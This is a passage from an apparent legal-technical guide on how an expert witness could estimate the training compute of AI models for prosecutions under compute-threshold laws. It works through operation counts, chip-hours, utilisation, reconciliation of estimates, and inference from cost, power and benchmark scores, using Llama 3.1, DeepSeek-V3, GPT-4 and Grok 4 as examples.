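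Intent is hard to prove. An engineer who cleared out old logs a year after the run, believing that no law applied, did not commit this offence. If the same engineer had done it the day after the company received a preservation letter, a jury could easily find that he meant to obstruct. An automatic system that kept deleting logs because nobody switched it off falls between these cases. The prosecutor would look for evidence that someone knew of the investigation, knew the system was still deleting logs, and chose to let it run. This is another reason to ask for the retention settings early.

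Section 1519 also leaves gaps. It protects federal matters, so a manager who destroyed logs to frustrate a purely Californian inquiry would face state charges instead, and California treats the destruction of evidence as a misdemeanour. It also doesn't require anyone to create records, so a laboratory that never logged its chips' detailed activity has destroyed nothing. Jurors may treat deletion as a sign of guilt, but they can't tell from an empty log whether the training run used 0.9 × 10^26 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

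## Calculating training compute from the developer's records

If the developer's records have survived, an expert can calculate training compute in two ways. Operation counting multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data it processed, and relies mainly on the research team's files. The hardware-time method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran, and relies mainly on scheduler records, invoices and chip readings. Because the two methods use different records, an error in one set will often make their results disagree.

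Most developers withhold the inputs to this calculation, so the best worked examples are two 2024 models whose developers published those inputs, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Newer and larger models would be closer to the cases a prosecutor would bring.

### Operation counting

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying numbers derived from the text by the model's parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. This calculation, called the forward pass, ends with a prediction of the next token.

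Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to improve the prediction. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass because it does two jobs. It carries the error back from each layer of the model to the one before, which takes two more operations per parameter, and it works out how far each parameter contributed to the error, which takes another two. The total is six:

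training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The software changes the parameters only once per batch of several million tokens, so the cost of the change itself disappears in the rounding.

The breakdown matters when a developer fine-tunes only part of a model and "freezes" the rest. Frozen parameters still need the forward pass and the step that carries the error back, but not the final calculation, so each takes four operations per token instead of six. If a laboratory freezes 360 billion of a model's 400 billion parameters, each token requires 1.68 trillion operations instead of 2.4 trillion, and an expert who missed the freezing would overstate the fine-tuning compute by more than 40 per cent.

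Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts its pre-training data at 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 operations,

which matches the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reports. The formula remains standard. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to thirteen small models. One row of its results also shows why an expert should work from exact inputs. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens should come to 8.4 × 10^22 operations, but the paper gives 9.3 × 10^22, presumably because its authors rounded the inputs after doing the sum.

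### What the short formula leaves out

In a step called attention, a transformer compares each token with others in the same passage of text. Longer passages need more comparisons, and the short formula leaves these comparisons out. In a benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1, Nvidia counts them in full for passages of 8,192 tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a count that DeepSeek's engineers made for the same model with passages of 4,096 tokens, alongside figures for DeepSeek's own model.

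| Count for Llama 3.1 405B | Operations per token | Total for 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 2.43 × 10^12 | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.45 × 10^12 | 3.82 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 2.65 × 10^12 | 4.14 × 10^25 |

Near the end of the run, Meta also trained on about 800 billion tokens in much longer passages, up to 128,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's research centre, allowed for these and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more than the short formula gives. Nvidia's method gives the same figure if the analyst treats all 800 billion tokens as belonging to full-length passages and counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, the only ones the model uses. Counting comparisons with later tokens as well, as Nvidia does, raises the total to about 4.3 × 10^25. Whether the chips performed those extra comparisons depends on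 the software.

Nvidia's calculation also assumes 16 groups in part of the attention step, where Meta's report lists 8, but this adds only about 1 per cent. These discrepancies do not matter for Llama, which is far above the European threshold and far below the American ones whichever count is used. For a model that the short formula puts at 9.6 × 10^25, the choice of count would decide whether it crossed 10^26. The expert therefore has to choose her method and explain it before she knows which answer it gives. The short formula is safer for a prosecutor because, for a model trained in full, it leaves out some of the work and so errs in the defendant's favour.

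### Counting the tokens

The token count in the formula is the number of tokens that passed through the model, which can differ from the number in the dataset. If a developer runs the same 10 trillion tokens through the model twice, the count is 20 trillion. The count can also be smaller than the dataset if a run stops before it reaches the end of its data.

The training log is the most direct evidence. A run proceeds in numbered steps that each process one batch, so multiplying steps by batch size gives the number of tokens processed. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens, then increased them to 8 million after 252 million tokens and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. At those sizes, processing 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 1.15 million steps, which roughly agrees with the 1.2 million in Meta's training schedule.

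The two token counts differ more when the batch sizes aren't rounded. Meta's report describes the largest batch as 128 groups of chips, each handling 16 passages of 8,192 tokens. That makes 16,777,216 tokens, about 5 per cent more than 16 million. If the smaller batches were rounded in the same way, a full 1.2 million steps would have processed about 17.3 trillion tokens, 11 per cent more than the 15.6 trillion Meta reports. The run most likely stopped before completing the planned schedule. The published figures also leave it unclear whether the 15.6 trillion includes the 800 billion tokens in long passages. An investigator with the final checkpoint could find out whether the run stopped early by reading the step number saved in it, and whether the total includes the 800 billion by comparing that checkpoint with the one saved when the long passages began.

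### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The formula should include only the active parameters, those used to process a given token, because the rest add no computation.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Each token goes to eight experts selected for it and one that all tokens share. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

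6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and well above the European threshold of 10^25, although the model in fact stayed below it. An investigator could easily make this mistake, because the size of a checkpoint shows the total number of parameters. The active number depends on the model's configuration file, so she should ask for both.

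Zhao and colleagues give a more detailed count for DeepSeek-V3 of 250 billion operations per token, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24. They label the figure "GFLOPS", a unit of speed, although it is clearly a number of operations. A jury may see the same mistake in a defendant's own documents. The short formula and the detailed count differ by 13 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, compared with less than 1 per cent for Llama by the same team's method. An expert should therefore not assume that a formula with a small error for one design will have a small error for another.

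### Hardware time

The second method needs four inputs:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The number of chips and the hours they ran come from the scheduler or the invoices, often already multiplied together as chip-hours. The manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed. Utilisation is harder to establish.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip for the 405-billion-parameter model. Nvidia puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. Before any allowance for utilisation, the chips could have performed

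30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

That is the most the chips could have performed, and it exceeds 10^26 operations. The actual count was only 3.8 × 10^25, so the chips achieved about 35 per cent of their peak. To reach 10^26 they would have needed 91 per cent, far above the 20 to 60 per cent that Erben and colleagues describe as typical. A prosecutor who had the hours but overlooked utilisation would wrongly accuse Meta of crossing the threshold.

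The model card's headline total of 39.3 million hours covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1. An expert who attributed all those hours to the largest model would raise the ceiling to 1.4 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that utilisation was only 27 per cent.

### Finding utilisation in the records

Utilisation usually comes from the time each training step took. Training software commonly logs this, and the calculation is

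utilisation = operations per step ÷ (seconds per step × chips × peak speed).

In one of Nvidia's benchmarks, 576 H100s trained Llama 3.1 405B on 252 passages per step, and each step took 11.24 seconds. Training on one passage takes 2.17 × 10^16 operations, so each chip performed about 8.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 43 per cent of its peak in the 8-bit format that the benchmark used.

The top line of this formula is itself an operation count. If the expert puts the result back into the hardware-time formula, the chips, seconds and peak speed cancel, leaving operations per step multiplied by the number of steps. The two totals will therefore always agree, and presenting the second as confirmation of the first would count the same evidence twice. The hardware method is independent only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the chips' own detailed activity counters.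 Without such readings, the expert can still use the chip-hours to check whether the utilisation they imply is believable.

Utilisation also varies within a run. Meta reports 43 per cent when it used 8,192 chips, 41 per cent with 16,384, and 38 per cent on the longest passages. Midday heat changed the run's speed by 1 to 2 per cent. These figures cover only the time the chips were training, which Meta says was more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time, with the rest lost to restarts and other interruptions. Running at 40 per cent of peak for 90 per cent of the time gives 36 per cent overall, close to the 35 per cent calculated from the chip-hours.

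A utilisation figure borrowed from a benchmark would give a less accurate estimate. Nvidia's benchmark of the same model reached 54 per cent on 2,304 chips in the 16-bit format, but it ran for only 50 steps and did not include a month of breakdowns. Applied to Meta's hours, that figure would give 5.9 × 10^25 operations, more than 50 per cent above the true total.

Logs from very large clusters are unwieldy. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. A prosecutor can start with averages too, but she should obtain the logs behind them, because the defence is entitled to ask how the developer's software calculated the averages and whether they include the hours when nothing was running.

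### Number formats

The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. In Nvidia's benchmarks on 576 chips, a training step took 17.5 seconds in 16-bit and 11.0 seconds in 8-bit. The number of operations was the same in both cases, but utilisation fell from 55 to 44 per cent because the chips ran less than twice as fast in 8-bit.

An expert must therefore use the peak speed and utilisation for the same number format. For the 8-bit run, combining the 8-bit peak with the 16-bit utilisation would overstate the compute by about a quarter, while combining the 16-bit peak with the 8-bit utilisation would give half the correct figure.

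For DeepSeek-V3, the ceiling is above or below the European threshold of 10^25 operations depending on the number format. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, the ceiling is 9.5 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit and 1.9 × 10^25 in 8-bit. Adding the 124,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on longer passages and post-training raises the 16-bit ceiling to 9.9 × 10^24, still just below the threshold.

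DeepSeek ran most of the large matrix calculations in 8-bit and kept attention in higher precision, so the true ceiling lies somewhere between the two figures. Finding it would require a breakdown of chip time by type of calculation. A regulator who knew only the chip hours and was told that the format was 16-bit could rule out a breach, since the chips could not have reached 10^25 operations even at full speed. A regulator who was told 8-bit could not rule one out, since 53 per cent utilisation would have been enough to cross the threshold. That is higher than DeepSeek achieved, but within the range that Erben and colleagues call typical. Counting the operations gives 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

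| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operation count (short formula) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Ceiling at 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Ceiling at 8-bit peak | Not relevant | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 35% of the 16-bit peak, 17% of the 8-bit peak |

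When models using different number formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total, but call it conservative because the European rules are meant to catch risky models. In a criminal trial, the conservative choice is to avoid overestimating, so the prosecutor should calculate with the slower 16-bit peak unless the run's settings show that it used 8-bit arithmetic.

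### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires separate counts for generating the attempts and for training on them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses about two operations per active parameter, while training on it uses the usual six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for two of every eight operations.

Generation's share of the compute rises quickly when the developer discards attempts. Meta's post-training of Llama 3 included a simpler method related to reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and a second model picked the best one for further training. If the answers are of similar length, each token that Meta kept took 20 to 60 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so generation made up between 77 and 91 per cent of those operations. The second model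 also has to process every answer, which adds two operations per token for each of its own parameters.

Suppose that a laboratory's model has 200 billion active parameters, that it generates 20 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, and that the software trains on 5 trillion of them:

- generating the attempts: 2 × 200 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^24 operations
- training on the selected attempts: 6 × 200 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^24 operations

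An expert who read only the training log would find the compute used to train on the attempts but miss the compute used to generate them. Generation often runs on separate machines with their own software, and the token counts are in those machines' logs. The training log may also not show repeated work. Engineers sometimes train several times on the same batch of attempts, and each pass adds another six operations per parameter per token.

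Chip-hours are a poor guide to the computation used in this stage. Pre-training uses the chips efficiently because they process whole passages at once. During generation they produce one token at a time and, as Zhao and colleagues explain, spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so utilisation can fall far below the pre-training figure. If 10,000 H100s spent 30 days on reinforcement learning, their 16-bit ceiling would be 2.6 × 10^25 operations. At 35 per cent utilisation they would have performed 9 × 10^24, but at 10 per cent only 2.6 × 10^24. An expert who applies the pre-training utilisation to reinforcement learning may therefore overstate the defendant's computation several times over.

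DeepSeek has published figures for R1, a reasoning model that it built from V3 and that depended on this stage. Its paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, reports about 147,000 H800 hours, including the hours spent generating some of the training data. Those hours allow at most 5.2 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, about a twentieth of the ceiling for V3, so even a large error in utilisation could hardly change the combined total. The same error could change the total substantially for a developer that spends as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Erben and colleagues found that, apart from DeepSeek, the makers of reasoning models had shared no detailed information about their training methods or how they divided their compute, so for those models only the developer's internal logs can supply the token counts.

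### Reconciling the two methods

Once she has the operation count and the chip-hours, the expert divides the count by the hardware ceiling to find the implied utilisation. Suppose that a laboratory rented 48,000 H100s for 80 days and trained in 16-bit. Its chips could have performed at most 3.28 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory's experiment tracker lists one run, with 300 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.0 × 10^25 operations, which is below an American threshold. The implied utilisation is 27 per cent.

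The step times in the same tracker show that the chips reached 40 per cent of peak performance whenever the run was going. With interruptions on the scale that Meta reported, the average should have been about 36 per cent, and the total about 1.18 × 10^26. The difference of 2.8 × 10^25 corresponds to about 19 days of the whole cluster's time. The chips may have stood idle, another team may have used them, or the laboratory may have trained on 16 trillion more tokens that the tracker doesn't show, in which case it crossed the threshold.

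The mismatch alone does not show which explanation is correct, but each would leave different evidence. Idle chips draw little power. Another team's work would appear in the scheduler under different names. An unlisted extension of the run would leave checkpoints with step numbers higher than the tracker's last entry.

| Result of the comparison | Possible causes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Implied utilisation well below the figure from step times | Runs missing from the tracker, other jobs on the same chips, idle time, undercounted tokens | Scheduler entries, checkpoints, power readings |
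| Implied utilisation above about 60 per cent | Chips or hours missing, tokens counted twice after restarts, wrong number format | Other cloud providers' invoices, restart records, run settings |
| Implied utilisation above 100 per cent | Total parameters used instead of active ones, unit errors | Model configuration file, original documents |
| Exact agreement | One figure calculated from the other | Invoices and meter readings |

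The third row would have exposed the mistake with DeepSeek-V3's parameters. Dividing 6.0 × 10^25 by the 16-bit ceiling gives an impossible utilisation of more than 600 per cent. An error in the opposite direction would not exceed the ceiling, but an absurdly low utilisation is just as revealing. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing AI research assistants, includes a test statement that gives DeepSeek-V3's training time as "2,788M" H800 hours, a thousand times the true 2.788 million. A human annotator apparently let it pass. That figure would put the ceiling at about 10^28 operations and utilisation at 0.03 per cent, and DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about 155 years to accumulate that many hours.

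Exact agreement between figures is also suspicious, because one may have been calculated from the other. DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, that is exactly the total it reports, 2.664 million hours. This suggests that somebody multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens instead of measuring the total hours. This isn't dishonest, and the result may be close to the truth, but it would leave out restarts and slow days. It also can't confirm the token count, because the token count was used to calculate it.

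Reconciliation is limited when several programs share a chip. Erben and colleagues point out that the usual readings don't show how much of the chip each program used. If a laboratory trained one model and generated data with another on the same chips, the expert can't divide the hours between the two models and has to rely on the token counts for each.

Reconciliation is also better at exposing crude tampering than careful tampering. If a manager deletes three weeks of entries from the tracker, the operation count falls but the cloud provider's invoice doesn't change, so the implied utilisation drops. A more careful manager might replace the log with one showing fewer, slower steps over the same 80 days, so that the count, step times and invoice are all consistent with a believable utilisation of 27 per cent. To expose him, the prosecutor would need a record he had not altered, such as the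 checkpoints' creation times or a copy of the step log on another server.

The two methods should agree more closely when the inputs are better. Across 23 models with both estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. They consider a factor of two ordinary and suggest that a regulator should suspect non-compliance when the gap exceeds a factor of ten. Those tolerances suit a regulator working from a company's summary figures. A factor of two would leave most cases near a threshold undecided, but an expert with full logs should do much better, as the Llama figures show. Even perfect records would not yield an exact number, because the software that turns a model into instructions for the chips can add or combine operations.

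Erben and colleagues recommend combining the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the smaller number. In court, a single figure would hide the difference between the estimates. If operation counting gave 0.8 × 10^26 and hardware time gave 1.3 × 10^26, the harmonic mean would be 0.99 × 10^26 and the ordinary average 1.05 × 10^26, so the choice of average would decide whether the model crossed a threshold of 10^26. The expert should report both estimates and find out why they differ.

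## Estimating training compute when records are missing

An expert without the developer's step logs and token counts can still use the two formulas by estimating each missing input. Researchers routinely do this for models whose developers publish nothing, but they look for the most likely value. A prosecutor has to prove the minimum amount of computation consistent with the evidence, and most evidence from outside the company shows only the maximum it could have done.

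### Epoch AI's methods and grades

If the developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI calculates the number of training operations from them. If only the chips and the training time are known, it uses the hardware-time method and assumes a typical utilisation rate. For closed models it often has neither set of figures, so it estimates compute from remarks about cost or from the model's test scores.

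The grades in Epoch's database are 90 per cent confidence intervals, so Epoch expects the true value to fall outside the stated range about one time in ten.

| Grade | Error in either direction | Typical reason for the grade | Lower end of the range for an estimate of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or Epoch had to assume only the utilisation | 1.7 × 10^26 |
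| Likely | Factor of 10 | Another important detail was ambiguous | 5 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | Epoch had to assume a range for the hardware or the training time | 1.6 × 10^25 |

Small gaps in the evidence can lower an estimate's confidence grade. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for one week on a single chip, but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Those details could change the compute total by a factor of four, enough to move an estimate from "Confident" to "Likely".

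Epoch's confidence grade reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute may be better known than the grade suggests. Epoch's main compute total includes pre-training but not fine-tuning, which it records in a separate column. An expert working under a law that counts fine-tuning, such as California's SB 53, would have to add the two figures together.

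### GPT-4

Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 rests on second-hand reports of the chips and training time, and Epoch uses it as an example of a speculative estimate. The best-known report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), appeared four months after the model's release. Patel and Wong credited "many sources" but named none, and the details were behind a paywall. According to a summary on Longport (2023), a share-trading platform, OpenAI had used about 2.15 × 10^25 operations on around 25,000 A100 chips over 90 to 100 days, with utilisation starting at 32 per cent. SemiAnalysis, the newsletter that published Patel and Wong's article, later gave the same total and number of days but only about 20,000 chips.

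At peak speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and 32 per cent of that is 2.15 × 10^25. With 20,000 chips, utilisation would have to be 40 per cent. Both utilisation rates are ordinary, so the arithmetic cannot show which chip count is right. As with DeepSeek's chip-hours, the exact match at 32 per cent suggests that somebody calculated one figure from another. If so, the total is only as reliable as its unnamed source. Epoch's similar figure adds little support unless the reports behind it came from different people.

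The hardware reports would still be useful in court if a witness could confirm them. Even at full speed, 25,000 A100s could not have reached 10^26 operations in 100 days, so OpenAI would not have crossed an American threshold set at that level. The smaller cluster would have needed only 21 per cent utilisation over the shorter period to reach the European threshold of 10^25.

### Grok 4

Epoch AI put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Its estimate of 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip starts from what is known about Grok-3 and assumes how much xAI scaled up. One public clue was xAI's remark at the launch, reported by Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok-3. The remark does not include the amount used for Grok-3,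 and it could refer to chip time or to operations, which can differ widely in reinforcement learning.

The 246 million hours allow at most 8.8 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. A total of 5 × 10^26 would require 57 per cent utilisation, above the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI considers typical, unless much of the work ran in 8-bit. At 35 per cent throughout, the total would be 3.1 × 10^26. If xAI spent half the hours on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation and the other half at 35 per cent, the total would be about 2.0 × 10^26. The chips would have had to average 11 per cent or less to stay at or below 10^26. A prosecutor who could prove the hours would have little trouble showing that utilisation was high enough to exceed 10^26, but the figure for the hours comes from company statements that Epoch AI calls vague.

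Epoch also estimates that the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. It calculated both figures from the same 246 million hours, so they don't corroborate its compute estimate. Independent evidence would have to come from measurements or sales records. xAI's data centre in Memphis ran mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time, so the company's gas suppliers may have invoices that show how much power it could have generated.

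### Traces that set a ceiling

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call the computation available to a customer its "compute budget", the speed of the rented cluster multiplied by the time the customer had it. Everything the customer ran must fit within that budget, so it is an upper bound for any single training run. Chip purchases, data centre size, power supply and cloud spending provide similar upper bounds.

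For the largest developers, the limit is too high to be useful. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. At that rate it would perform 10^26 operations in about six days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour, roughly the price Epoch assumed for Grok 4, that would rent about five billion H100-hours, enough for at most 1.8 × 10^28 operations. Most of that compute would not have gone into the final training run of any released model. Epoch AI found that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

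A ceiling says more about a smaller laboratory. Suppose that a cloud provider's invoices show that a laboratory rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days and released a model soon afterwards, and that the laboratory's own logs are gone. In 16-bit arithmetic the chips could have performed at most

20,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.54 × 10^26 operations.

The ceiling is above 10^26, but to prove that the laboratory crossed the threshold on these chips, the prosecutor would have to show utilisation above 65 per cent. At 35 per cent, the rate Meta's chips achieved on Llama 3.1, the total would be 5.4 × 10^25. To reach 10^26 at that rate, the laboratory would have needed about 37,000 chips for the same 90 days, or the same chips for 167 days.

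The defence might quote an even higher requirement from Heim and colleagues, who estimated that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At the chip's published 16-bit speed, however, about 38,000 would be enough, and the prosecution's expert should be ready to explain the difference.

Evidence of the number format could help the prosecutor more than any argument about typical utilisation. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic, the maximum possible compute doubles to 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and the chips would have crossed the threshold at only 33 per cent of their peak, less than the 44 per cent in Nvidia's benchmark. An invoice doesn't record the format, so the prosecutor would need surviving run settings or an engineer who remembers them.

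### Traces that can set a floor

**Electricity.** A meter reading can show how heavily a site's chips were used, and the power company has a copy. Under the power factors Epoch used for Grok 4, an H100 in training draws about 1.28 kilowatts on average, including its share of servers, switches and cooling, so 20,000 chips would use about 55 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. If the meter recorded that much, the chips were probably busy the whole time. A much lower reading would reduce the upper limit on the compute estimate.

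The overheads for servers and cooling need to be measured at the site. Epoch AI's general database uses lower factors, which would convert 55 gigawatt-hours into 53 million chip-hours, more than the 43 million the whole cluster could supply.

Converting energy to operations is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone constrain compute only weakly, because the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of work. The expert therefore needs a minimum number of operations per kilowatt-hour, which she could try to find by running the recovered model on similar machines. If she measured at least 9 × 10^17 operations per kilowatt-hour, 55 gigawatt-hours would imply at least about 5 × 10^25 operations, provided the site used all that energy to train this model.

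The pattern of power use over time might rebut a claim that the chips were serving customers, but it would not show how many operations the training took. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that, in simulations, this method detected undisguised training in at least 96 per cent of cases, with false alarms in 1 per cent.

Cloud providers already record which machines a customer used and for how long, and Heim and colleagues consider these billing records very difficult for customers to falsify. Some providers also collect readings from inside each machine, such as how busy the chips were and how much data moved through their memory. If the provider kept counts of the operations performed, the expert would not need to assume a utilisation figure.

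A provider's counters record everything the chips did, including recalculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recalculation. If a provider's counters showed 1.3 × 10^26 operations and the same proportion applied, the total without recalculation would be 8.7 × 10^25. American statutes do not mention recalculation, so the prosecutor would have to subtract it unless the judge ruled that it counts.

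**Model weights and witnesses.** If agents seize the model's weights (its trained parameters) with the configuration file, the expert can establish how many parameters the model uses for each token. To estimate training compute, the expert also needs to know how much data the model processed. The files that developers use to serve customers usually don't include the training step number, so the expert can't get this from them, but a witness can testify to it.

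Suppose the laboratory's model has 300 billion active parameters. Training takes about 1.8 trillion operations per token, so the run crossed 10^26 operations if it processed more than about 56 trillion tokens. An engineer who prepared the data may remember the number of tokens even if she doesn't know the number of operations. If she says 60 trillion, the total is 1.08 × 10^26. If she was rounding up from 55 trillion, it is 9.9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The prosecutor would look for a second witness, a data inventory or a message from the time to confirm her figure.

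The stored dataset itself is weaker evidence, since its size need not match the number of tokens processed.

The rented chips also provide a check on the engineer's memory. To process 60 trillion tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, the 20,000 H100s would have had to run at 70 per cent utilisation, which is implausible. She may be wrong, the run may have used 8-bit arithmetic, or the laboratory may have used chips that the invoices do not cover.

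### Inferring compute from performance

High scores on difficult tests may suggest that a model's developer used a lot of compute, but they don't prove it. Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores by taking models with known training compute and fitting a curve for each test that relates compute to score. It then finds the compute that would match a closed model's score on each test and takes the median of these estimates.

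Epoch checked the method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model | True compute | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
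| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The method wrongly put Qwen-2.5 and a smaller Llama model above the European threshold. It estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the Llama model, which actually used 6.3 × 10^24. Both errors would have counted against an innocent developer. Such overestimates are more likely for later models, because developers keep getting better results from the same compute. Epoch declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason.

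A model can outperform another that took more compute to train. GPT-5, for example, beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks although it very likely took less training compute. Epoch AI estimated that new reinforcement learning techniques had made it possible to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer that had spent about $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. These numbers are rough and exclude the cost of the experiments needed to develop the techniques. Heim and Koessler cite earlier estimates that post-training improvements can match the gain from using 5 to 20 times more training compute. On those estimates, a model that performs like one trained with 10^26 operations may have needed only 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 operations.

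The estimates for GPT-4.5 conflict. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, apparently based on test scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch used hardware evidence, including satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, to estimate that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35 per cent utilisation in 16-bit precision, that comes to between 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 operations. The list's figure is below the American threshold, while the whole hardware range is above it. The low end of that range would match the list's figure if utilisation was only 21 per cent, but no public evidence shows whether it was.

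Scaling laws have the same weakness. An outside expert who estimates a model's compute from its error rate has to assume that the defendant's design and data resembled those of the models in the study. Small differences matter because errors fall slowly as compute grows. If each doubling of compute cut the error rate by 3.5 per cent, and better data had given the defendant's model the same reduction, the expert would estimate twice the true compute. The forecast in the developer's own run plan is much better evidence, because the developer knew its design.

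### Inferring compute from cost

A statement about cost is attractive to a prosecutor because it can come from the defendant, but converting dollars into operations requires a price per chip-hour, a utilisation figure and a number format. If an executive said a run cost exactly $50 million, that would have paid for 17 to 33 million H100-hours at $1.50 to $3 each, the range Epoch used for GPT-4.5. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation in 16-bit, the total could be between 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.9 × 10^25 operations.

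Executives rarely give exact training costs, and "cost" may or may not include salaries, failed runs and discounts. Epoch based its wide range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments suggesting that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". For Mistral Large, Epoch combined a known training cost with a cloud company's hourly price and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. If Mistral had paid 15 per cent more per hour than that price, the estimate would have been about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

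The most fragile entry on Epoch's list combines several of these inferences. Inflection, a start-up, said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 scored better on tests than the company's previous model, which had used 1.0 × 10^25, so Epoch assumed that the newer model had used at least as much. That assumption, which GPT-5 later showed to be unreliable, raised the estimate to the European threshold.

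An expert should also check where a published cost came from. Epoch AI often calculates a model's cost from its estimated operations, so turning that cost back into operations would only return the original estimate.

### Usage on several sites or accounts

The missing chips in the example might be on another account. Suppose investigators find that the laboratory rented another 20,000 H100s from a second provider during the same 90 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, the two clusters together would have performed 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which matches the engineer's figure of 60 trillion tokens. But this supports the charge only if both clusters trained the same model. If 15 per cent of the work on the second cluster was unrelated, the total falls just below 10^26.

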